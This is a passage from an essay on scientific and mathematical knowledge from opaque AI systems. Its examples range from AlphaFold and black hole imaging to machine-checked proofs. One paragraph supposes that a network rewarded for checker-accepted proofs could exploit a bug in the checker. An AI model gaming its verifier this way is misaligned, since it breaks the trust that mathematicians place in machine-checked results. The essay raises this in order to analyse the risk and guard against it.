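*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) gives an example from cosmology. Researchers trained a network on about a million galaxies from 2,000 simulated universes. Using data on a single galaxy, it could predict the density of matter in that galaxy's whole simulated universe to within about 10 percent. This would be a remarkable finding if every real galaxy carried such a trace of the universe around it. But a network trained on either of two families of simulations failed on galaxies from the other. Each network may have learned a quirk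 of the software that produced its galaxies. As long as nobody knows what the networks learned, it is hard to say whether any of it applies to real galaxies.

The concept behind AlphaZero's 21.Qd2 is just as hard to put into words. But a player can at least confirm on a board that the move works, whereas cosmologists have only one universe and no known value of its density to check an estimate against.

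### Networks that only make suggestions

In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) argues that opacity is harmless when a network's output leads scientists to a hypothesis that they then test by other means, but causes trouble when they treat the output itself as a finding. He draws on an old distinction between the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with ideas, and the context of justification, in which they show that the ideas are right.

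In one of Duede's examples, mathematicians suspected that a knot's geometric properties were connected with its algebraic ones, but didn't know exactly how. They trained a network to predict an algebraic property, the signature, from geometric measurements. The network was right about 78 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing, so there probably was a connection. They then found that three of the measurements accounted for most of the network's accuracy, and used these to formulate a conjecture. A proof of such a conjecture doesn't use the network, so the network's opacity can't weaken it.

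The network wasn't completely opaque to the mathematicians, however, because they could find out which measurements mattered. Otherwise, they would have learned that a connection probably existed but not where to look for it. A more opaque network might have kept them from finding the conjecture, though it wouldn't have made any proof less sound.

Duede's argument also works best when scientists can test hypotheses quickly, because a bad hint then wastes little time. When a test takes a year in a laboratory, they need some reason to follow one hint rather than another, and it would help to know why the network produced each one. In a footnote, Duede gives protein folding as a case where the argument doesn't apply, because there the network's outputs are the findings.

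### The shape of a protein and how it folds

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional structure. Biologists can determine the structure with X-rays and other laboratory methods, but these are slow and expensive, and by 2020 they had produced only about 170,000 structures. AlphaFold learned from known structures to predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. It has since predicted more than 200 million structures, covering nearly all known proteins. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

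A fair test of such a program needs proteins whose structures are not yet public, so the organisers of CASP, a regular contest, give entrants only the sequences of such proteins. Assessors then compare the predictions with laboratory results. AlphaFold also gives a confidence score for each part of a structure. These checks support its predictions in general, but most of the 200 million predicted structures have not been checked in a laboratory. If just 1 percent were seriously wrong, there would be two million seriously wrong structures.

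An AlphaFold prediction is rather like the final position of a chess game without the moves. It shows where the atoms end up, but not how the chain got there or why this sequence produces this shape and not another. Scientists think that physical forces determine the fold and that the sequence contains the necessary information, but they have no general theory of how the sequence leads to the shape. A biologist can change one amino acid and run the program again, much as a chess player can put a pawn back on h7 and rerun the engine, but both get a new answer without an explanation.

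Zakharova, in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, asks whether these predictions are even scientific knowledge. She sets out three claims that all seem plausible:

1. AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge.
2. An untested prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows from a theory, law or mechanism that is itself scientific knowledge.
3. Scientific knowledge can't be strongly opaque, meaning that no human knows it or has any way to reach it.

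The claims conflict because any principle of folding that AlphaFold uses is strongly opaque. The third claim implies that such a principle isn't scientific knowledge, and the second implies that the predictions that depend on it aren't either.

Zakharova accepts the first two claims and rejects the third. She supports the first by noting that scientists use AlphaFold's structures in drug research without testing each one. She supports the second by comparing astronomers with an oracle. Astronomers know that Halley's comet will return in 2061 because they have a theory of its motion. An oracle that was good at predicting future Nobel Prize-winning discoveries would not have made those discoveries just by predicting them.

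It follows that AlphaFold must contain an implicit principle of folding, and that this principle is scientific knowledge even though no individual grasps it. To explain how this could be, Zakharova draws on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who holds that science as a social enterprise can know things that no scientist currently knows. On Bird's account, scientific knowledge has the form of a claim, comes from a process that tends to filter out falsehoods, and serves as an input to further research or decisions. A reviewed book in a library can meet these conditions even when nobody remembers its contents.

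But someone can go to the library and read the book. According to Bird, access is the main way knowledge plays its social role. A later version of *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* answers that access has mattered only because humans have done most of the work in science so far, and that AlphaFold's principle already guides research through the structures it produces. But the credit for this guidance seems to belong to the structures, which scientists can read, use and correct, rather than to the principle. It is also doubtful that the principle has the form of a claim, since no one can state it. The later version assumes that such a principle exists, and admits that AlphaFold might instead use shortcuts that don't reflect how proteins fold.

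The same paper uses the discovery of Neptune to show that a prediction can be knowledge before anyone confirms it. Astronomers inferred the planet's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and observers then found it there. But one of those astronomers, Urbain Le Verrier, later inferred from irregularities in Mercury's orbit that another planet lay close to the Sun, and no such planet exists. Even a prediction from a well-established theory may need checking before it counts as knowledge.

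A simpler solution is to relax the second claim, so that an untested prediction can also be knowledge if it comes from enough data by a method with good safeguards against error. The later version objects that this only repeats what everyone accepts, that AlphaFold is reliable. It also argues that knowing AlphaFold's success rate is like knowing that most lottery tickets lose, which isn't enough to know that a particular ticket will lose. The comparison seems unfair, because every ticket has the same odds, whereas AlphaFold's prediction depends on the protein's sequence. If this kind of reliability is enough, biologists can know the shapes of many proteins without anyone counting an unstatable principle as knowledge. They would know that a protein has a certain shape but not why, just as Nina knows that 9.Bg5 is the best move but not why.

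### Pictures of a black hole

Biologists who doubt a structure predicted by AlphaFold can try to determine it in a laboratory, but astronomers have no comparable way to check an image of a black hole. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world to get the resolution of one as wide as the Earth. Because there are only a few telescopes, the data have large gaps, and very different images would fit the data. Imaging programs fill the gaps by assuming, for example, that the picture is fairly smooth.

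Doboszewski and Elder ask whether astronomers could use machine learning for this work. The telescopes collect data faster than people can analyse them, and an image released in 2025 used observations from 2021. Opacity hardly matters when people can check the results. In one search of old Hubble telescope images for asteroid trails, 11,482 volunteers found 1,488 trails, which researchers used to train a network. The network then found 2,487 more candidates. Scientists confirmed 1,701 of these without needing to know how the network had picked them.

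For black holes, Doboszewski and Elder propose stricter conditions. Developers should train a program on a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities and keep track of its biases. They should first test it on objects that astronomers have already studied by other means. If astronomers want to use it on other objects, its results should agree with those of independent methods. The Event Horizon Telescope team already uses agreement as a test. It accepts the ring in its images because several programs produced one, but it doesn't trust the bright spots on the ring, because their positions changed with the method. As with two chess engines, such agreement is weaker evidence if the methods share their errors.

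The program PRIMO shows where shared errors could come from. It made an image about twice as sharp as the 2019 picture of the black hole in the galaxy M87, using the same data. It filled gaps in the data with patterns from 30,720 snapshots of simulated hot gas around a black hole, so if the simulations are wrong about fine details, the sharper picture may be wrong too. In encouraging tests for M87, PRIMO could reconstruct images of black holes even after training on random patterns instead of simulated gas, although it needed more patterns.

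Astronomers have more reason to worry about simulations of Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. In an analysis that did not use machine learning, they compared these simulations with 11 constraints from observations, and none of the standard ones met them all. Six less conventional simulations did at first, but each failed at least one constraint when astronomers ran it for longer. The fault could lie in the physics, the numerical methods or one of the measurements. Doboszewski and Elder call these simulations opaque because scientists can't tell which features account for their successes and failures.

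This makes Boge's contrast between simulations and networks less sharp, since astronomers wrote these equations and still can't find the mistake. But they can list possible sources of it, such as the treatment of electrons or the tilt of the gas disc, and change them one at a time. The case also supports Räz and Beisbart. Astronomers have plenty of observations to compare with their simulations, but they can't explain the behaviour of Sagittarius A*, partly because they don't understand the simulations well enough.

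### Prediction as an aim

The aim in chess is to win, and a winning move needs no explanation. Science has several aims, and opacity may obstruct some more than others. Ratti (2026) uses this point in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* against Humphreys, who feared that machine learning would displace human scientists because humans can't translate a network's internal representations into their own terms.

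Ratti's main example is cancer genomics. Biologists often explain a disease by describing a mechanism: which molecules do what, and how these activities fit together. They can't extract such a mechanism from a model with a very large number of features, and adding features often improves the predictions but makes the task even harder. But biologists also want to sort tumours into types, and for this they can compare a network's types with clinical and laboratory measurements without knowing how the network arrived at its types. Scientists also keep control of other choices, such as which data to use and whether it is worse to miss a tumour or to raise a false alarm.

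Ratti concludes that opacity reduces scientists' control only for "a narrow set of scientific goals". But explanation is not a narrow goal, and Ratti's point that tools influence scientists' aims is a reason to worry about it. If the best available program can classify tumours but can't help explain them, biologists may start to give classification priority.

There is some evidence that researchers are moving from interpretable models to predictive ones. *From inference to prediction* (Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski, 2026) searched titles and abstracts for 255 machine-learning techniques and found 4.9 million publications from 1990 to 2025. It classed methods such as linear regression, which show how much each variable contributes, as tools for inference, and neural networks as tools for prediction. Predictive methods have been displacing inferential ones even in the health and social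 sciences, where researchers have traditionally wanted models they could interpret. Since 2022, researchers have also relied more on commercial models whose data and workings they cannot access.

This classification is crude, because researchers also use regression to make predictions, and the mathematicians who studied knots used a neural network to find something they could prove. The figures therefore show that methods have changed, but only suggest that fewer scientists are looking for explanations.

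## What is missing when a theorem is proved but not understood?

In mathematics, unlike in astronomy or medicine, a correct proof settles a question for good, and the people who find it can write down every step. Yet for half a century mathematicians have had theorems that they could be sure of but did not feel they understood.

### Colouring maps by computer

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map on a flat surface so that countries sharing a border have different colours. Francis Guthrie raised the question in 1852 while colouring a map of English counties. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken answered it in 1976 with a proof that relied on a computer.

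They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest of these. If one of its countries had only three neighbours, removing that country would leave a smaller map, which could be coloured with four colours. The three neighbours would use at most three of them, leaving a colour for the missing country. Four colours would then be enough for the whole map, so the smallest five-colour map can't contain such a country. Mathematicians call an arrangement reducible if they can rule it out in this way.

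Appel and Haken listed arrangements, at least one of which must occur in the smallest map needing five colours, and showed that all were reducible. Alfred Kempe had tried this in 1879 with four cases, but his argument for one was wrong. Appel and Haken needed 1,834, and their computer ran for more than a month, according to *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024).

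In *Proofs Versus Experiments*, Secco and Pereira (2017) retell Appel's memory of an early talk about the proof of the four-color theorem. Listeners over 40 could not believe a proof by computer, and those under 40 could not believe one with 700 pages of hand calculations.

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer had changed mathematical knowledge. Traditional proofs are convincing, and people can survey them and could in principle write them in a formal language. Nobody could survey the four-colour proof, because checking the computer's part by hand would take more than a lifetime. People accept that part because they trust the machine, based on experience with hardware and programs. Tymoczko concluded that running the program was a kind of experiment, which would make the four-colour theorem the first known *a posteriori* (from experience) rather than *a priori*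 (by reason alone).

Tymoczko used "survey" loosely, sometimes for checking every step and sometimes for taking in a proof at a glance. Secco and Pereira borrow a clearer distinction from the philosopher Bassler. A proof is *locally* surveyable if a person can check each step, and *globally* surveyable if a person can see why the steps together prove the theorem. Appel and Haken's proof is globally surveyable, since its plan fits into a paragraph, but not locally. Susan, who checked every multiplication behind Leela's move, could survey the calculation locally but not globally.

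### Was it really a new kind of knowledge?

Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with checking it. If a computer uses the same methods as people, it produces a proof in the ordinary sense, just as a brilliant mathematician's proof is still a proof even if hardly anyone can follow it. That seems right, but it leaves open how people know that the computer has produced one.

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that the proof had an empirical element but denied that this was new, because calculations have empirical aspects whether people or machines do them. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that people know the theorem only a posteriori. He added that a computer's report of a proof can still deserve more trust than a person's.

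These replies are about whether people know the theorem is true. E. R. Swart's reply comes closer to addressing understanding. Some mathematicians complained that the proof explained nothing, and Swart answered that if so, no proof by cases explains anything, whether it has few enough cases to check in one's head or too many to check without a machine. But the number of cases affects how easily a reader can understand the proof. A reader can hold three cases in mind and notice what they have in common, much as one can take in a network with nine weights. Any common reason is much harder to see across 1,834 cases.

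In the 1990s, the mathematician Robin Thomas helped find a simpler proof of the four-color theorem, which also needed a computer. But he wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that the result was "not yet fully understood".

### What a proof checker does

Doubts about errors turned out to be easier to remove. A proof checker is a program that reads a proof in a formal language and tests whether each step follows from earlier ones. In Lean, the most widely used such language in recent AI work, a proof that $P$ implies $Q$ is a function that turns any proof of $P$ into a proof of $Q$. If $h$ is such a function and $p$ is a proof of $P$, then

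$$h\,p$$

is a proof of $Q$. The checker only has to confirm that $p$ is the kind of input $h$ accepts. A long proof combines a huge number of steps about as simple as this one.

A proof checker works the same way whether a professor or a neural network wrote the proof, and whether or not the author understood it. Readers who trust the checker therefore don't need to trust the author. The checker's core can be small enough for people to read, and other programmers can write their own versions and compare the results.

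Machine checking does not establish whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI did not state the theorem claimed in the accompanying paper. Someone still has to read the statement and its definitions, but these are usually far shorter than the proof.

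### A priori knowledge from an opaque network

Duede and Davey ask whether people can know a theorem a priori on the basis of a computer's output. They start from the philosopher Tyler Burge's argument about memory. Suppose a mathematician needs a lemma and remembers proving it that morning. She can use it without first testing her memory, and her theorem doesn't become a claim about her brain. According to Burge, she is entitled to rely on her memory as long as she has no reason to doubt it.

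Burge extends this to Appel and Haken's program, which did what they would have done themselves, only faster. At any moment they could in principle have said which case it was working on and what it was doing. Duede and Davey call such a program "mathematically transparent" and agree with Burge that it can give people a priori knowledge.

A neural network is different. Suppose one has never been wrong about whether four colours are enough for a given map, and it now classifies every map on a long list as four-colourable. Its record is strong evidence, but nobody knows what method it used, so nobody can regard it as having done their reasoning for them. Burge makes a similar point about a genius whose explanations no one can follow. Duede and Davey go further and deny that trusting the genius's record gives people mathematical knowledge. Their standard is stricter than that of computational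 reliabilism, which holds that a good enough record can justify a belief.

They see two ways around the problem. If the network produces a short proof or a counterexample, people can check it themselves. If the proof is too long, the network can write it in a formal language and a transparent checker can verify it. People then know a priori that a correct proof exists, and so that the theorem is true, even if nobody could ever read the proof or understand how the network found it.

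This argument is weaker when an AI system finds the proof. People are entitled to rely on the checker only while they have no reason to doubt it. A bug in Appel and Haken's program would have been an accident, but developers may train a network by rewarding it whenever a checker accepts its proof, and the network can earn that reward by exploiting a bug in the checker. Mathematicians can guard against this by running several independent checkers, but the agreement of several programs is empirical evidence, much like the agreement of several instruments. Duede and Davey may therefore be right about an ideal checker, while confidence in actual AI proofs, though it can be very high, is partly empirical, as Prawitz would have expected.

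### Seventeen million lines about prime numbers

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the most extreme example so far. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann stated in 1859, concerns a function built from the sum $1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + \dots$. This function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. According to the hypothesis, those other points all have real part 1/2. It follows that the usual estimate of the number of primes up to $x$ is never wrong by much more than $\sqrt{x}$.

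On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had written with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof came as Lean code without a paper in English, and was probably longer than all the Lean code people had ever written. It has 17.4 million lines, and six checkers have accepted it. The formal statement is not in doubt either, because Lean's shared library already contained a reviewed definition of the hypothesis.

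Andrew Sutherland, who ran most of the checks, told NPR that nobody understood the proof, but that he was "more confident that this proof is correct" than he was about any other he had encountered.

Some of its ideas are within reach, however. Novaknown describes an outline by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein, which starts from a principle of Pafnuty Chebyshev's. If a whole number is divisible by many primes but is not too large, its size limits how many primes there can be. For example, there are 184,756 ways to choose 10 things from 20. This number is

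$$\frac{20 \times 19 \times \dots \times 11}{10 \times 9 \times \dots \times 1}.$$

The binomial coefficient $\binom{20}{10} = \frac{20 \cdot 19 \cdots 11}{10 \cdot 9 \cdots 1}$ equals 184,756. Every prime between 10 and 20 appears in the numerator and none of them can cancel, so 11, 13, 17 and 19 all divide it. Their product, 46,189, therefore can't be larger than 184,756. The same reasoning works for any $n$ and $2n$, and limits the number of primes between them.

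The new proof gets a much sharper limit by repeating a construction called a theta lift. With $m$ lifts, the gain grows in proportion to $m$ but the loss grows with $m^2$. The loss stays within bounds for up to about $\sqrt{x}$ lifts, which gives the exponent of 1/2.

Mathematicians have the beginnings of a global survey, but the decisive steps are in an area where Alpöge admits having "little mastery", and he warned that his summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense". The outline shows where the 1/2 comes from but does not yet explain why the lifts behave as they do.

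The AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis probably has a shorter version, although the longest tablebase wins may have no short explanation. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge first put the proof's length at more than 250,000 pages, then said that figure was a joke and the proof was about 60,000 pages long. He had made the code long on purpose and suspected that most of it was unnecessary. Someone who read a line per second without stopping would finish in about 200 days, but would probably learn more from a good 50-page summary, which nobody can write yet.

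### Five pages about invariant subspaces

Less than two weeks later, Anthropic released a proof of a very different size. It concerns linear operators, which are rules that move vectors while respecting addition and scaling. A subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a vector out of it. Turning the plane by 90 degrees sends $(x, y)$ to $(-y, x)$, so no line through the origin stays in place. If the coordinates can be complex numbers, the line through $(1, -i)$ does, because the operator sends $(1, -i)$ to $(i, 1)$, which is $i$ times $(1, -i)$. With complex coordinates, every linear operator in a finite number of dimensions, two or more, has an invariant line.

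The invariant subspace problem is whether something similar is true in infinitely many dimensions. Vectors in Hilbert space can be infinite lists of complex numbers. One operator on this space puts a 0 at the front of every list and moves the entries along by one place. It has no invariant line, but the lists that begin with 0 form an invariant subspace. A bounded operator can't stretch vectors by more than some fixed factor, and a *closed* subspace contains all its limits. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded operator on Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero vector alone and the whole space.

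An internal Claude model found an operator with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. The paper is five pages long, according to Antipov's *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (2026). The formal version of the proof has 3,753 lines, less than a four-thousandth of the length of the Riemann proof, according to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026). The auditors rebuilt the proof, and three checkers accepted it.

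The auditors also tested the statement by removing the word "closed". The checker rightly rejected the proof, since the altered theorem is false. For any operator $T$ and any nonzero vector $x$, the finite combinations of $x, Tx, T^2x, \ldots$ form an invariant subspace, and there are too few of them to fill the whole space. A reader can therefore learn from this check, without reading the proof, that the real theorem depends on limits.

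Nobody can say how Claude's weights led to this operator, but readers can follow the argument without knowing that. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the proof, and the mathematician Cătălin Badea soon published a step-by-step account of the construction, which joins many small blocks that shift vectors. In 2023, two mathematicians had separately posted arguments for the opposite answer. Both arguments must contain a mistake, so in this case Claude, though opaque, was more reliable than the two mathematicians.

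One could use a "what if" question to test whether readers of Badea's account understand Claude's operator. Mathematicians have known since the 1950s that compact operators, which finite tables of numbers can approximate as closely as one likes, always have a closed invariant subspace. A reader who understands Claude's operator should be able to say what goes wrong if one tries to build a compact one the same way.

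### Easy to check, hard to motivate

People can also check every step of a short proof and still have no idea why anyone would have thought of it. Duede and Davey discuss a 2023 example in which researchers used a language model to look for large "cap sets". A cap set is a collection of lists of $n$ numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every place.

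One easily understood cap set consists of all the lists of length $n$ that contain only 0s and 1s. Three such entries add up to 0 or 3 only if they are all the same, so three lists that add up to zero modulo 3 in every place must be identical. The construction works for every $n$ and gives $2^n$ lists, or 256 when $n = 8$.

The language model wrote programs that generated candidate sets, a scoring function kept the best programs, and the model then tried to improve on them. This produced a cap set of 512 lists for $n = 8$, compared with the previous record of 496. Anyone can check this by taking each of the 130,816 pairs of lists, working out the only third list that would bring the total to zero, and confirming that it is not in the set.

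This check shows people that the set is a cap set, but not how to build a large one for $n = 9$, whereas the argument about 0s and 1s works for any $n$. In Hills' terms, the check gives them nothing to apply to a similar case. They may still find a reason, because the model's program is short enough to study and may show a pattern that the list of 512 does not.

### What mathematicians want from a proof

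In September 2026, before either of Anthropic's proofs, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medallists objected to how AI companies were using famous problems as benchmarks. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) describes solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. A famous problem used to be useful partly because nobody could solve it without new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas, until a student could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that AI companies will announce solutions too quickly for this to happen, and say that ideas from AI will never become "fully alive" unless people are willing to develop them.

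The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, require each submission to the 2027 conference to include a video in which an author explains the work. The programme committee's reason is that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The rule should catch authors who can't explain their papers at all, but Omar might still pass, because nobody can ask him follow-up questions in a video.

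Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, did not sign the declaration. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026), he writes that some mathematicians mainly want to understand, and solve problems in order to do so, while others mainly want to solve problems, and seek understanding because it helps them do that. He does not think either attitude is wrong.

But Gowers agrees with the medallists that people learn a lot from working on a problem, even if they fail. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by looking at the differences between cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have differences of 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next are 6 and 6. He found that taking differences of $n$th powers $n$ times always gives the constant $n!$. This didn't help him prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but he later understood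 the subject much better than if a teacher had told him the pattern. The chess students lost this same benefit when they could press a button for the best move.

Others expect people to come to understand AI proofs as they have human ones. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out that the classification of finite simple groups already takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb, and that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't digested. He adds that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret an AI proof, but that this could make them think harder about what is worth understanding. In the other reply, M. Levent Doğan agrees with the medallists that understanding matters more than results. But he objects that universities and journals have long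 rewarded people for producing papers, and says mathematicians should change their own incentives too.

Early evidence partly supports Nguyen. Badea's account appeared within days of Claude's operator, and Rubinstein had an outline of the Riemann proof within about ten days. But these are two of the most famous problems in mathematics, and many people want to understand the answers. OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers, and it is much less clear who will do the same for those. Even sustained attention may not bring full understanding. Thomas still found the four-colour theorem puzzling after more than 20 years and a simpler proof.
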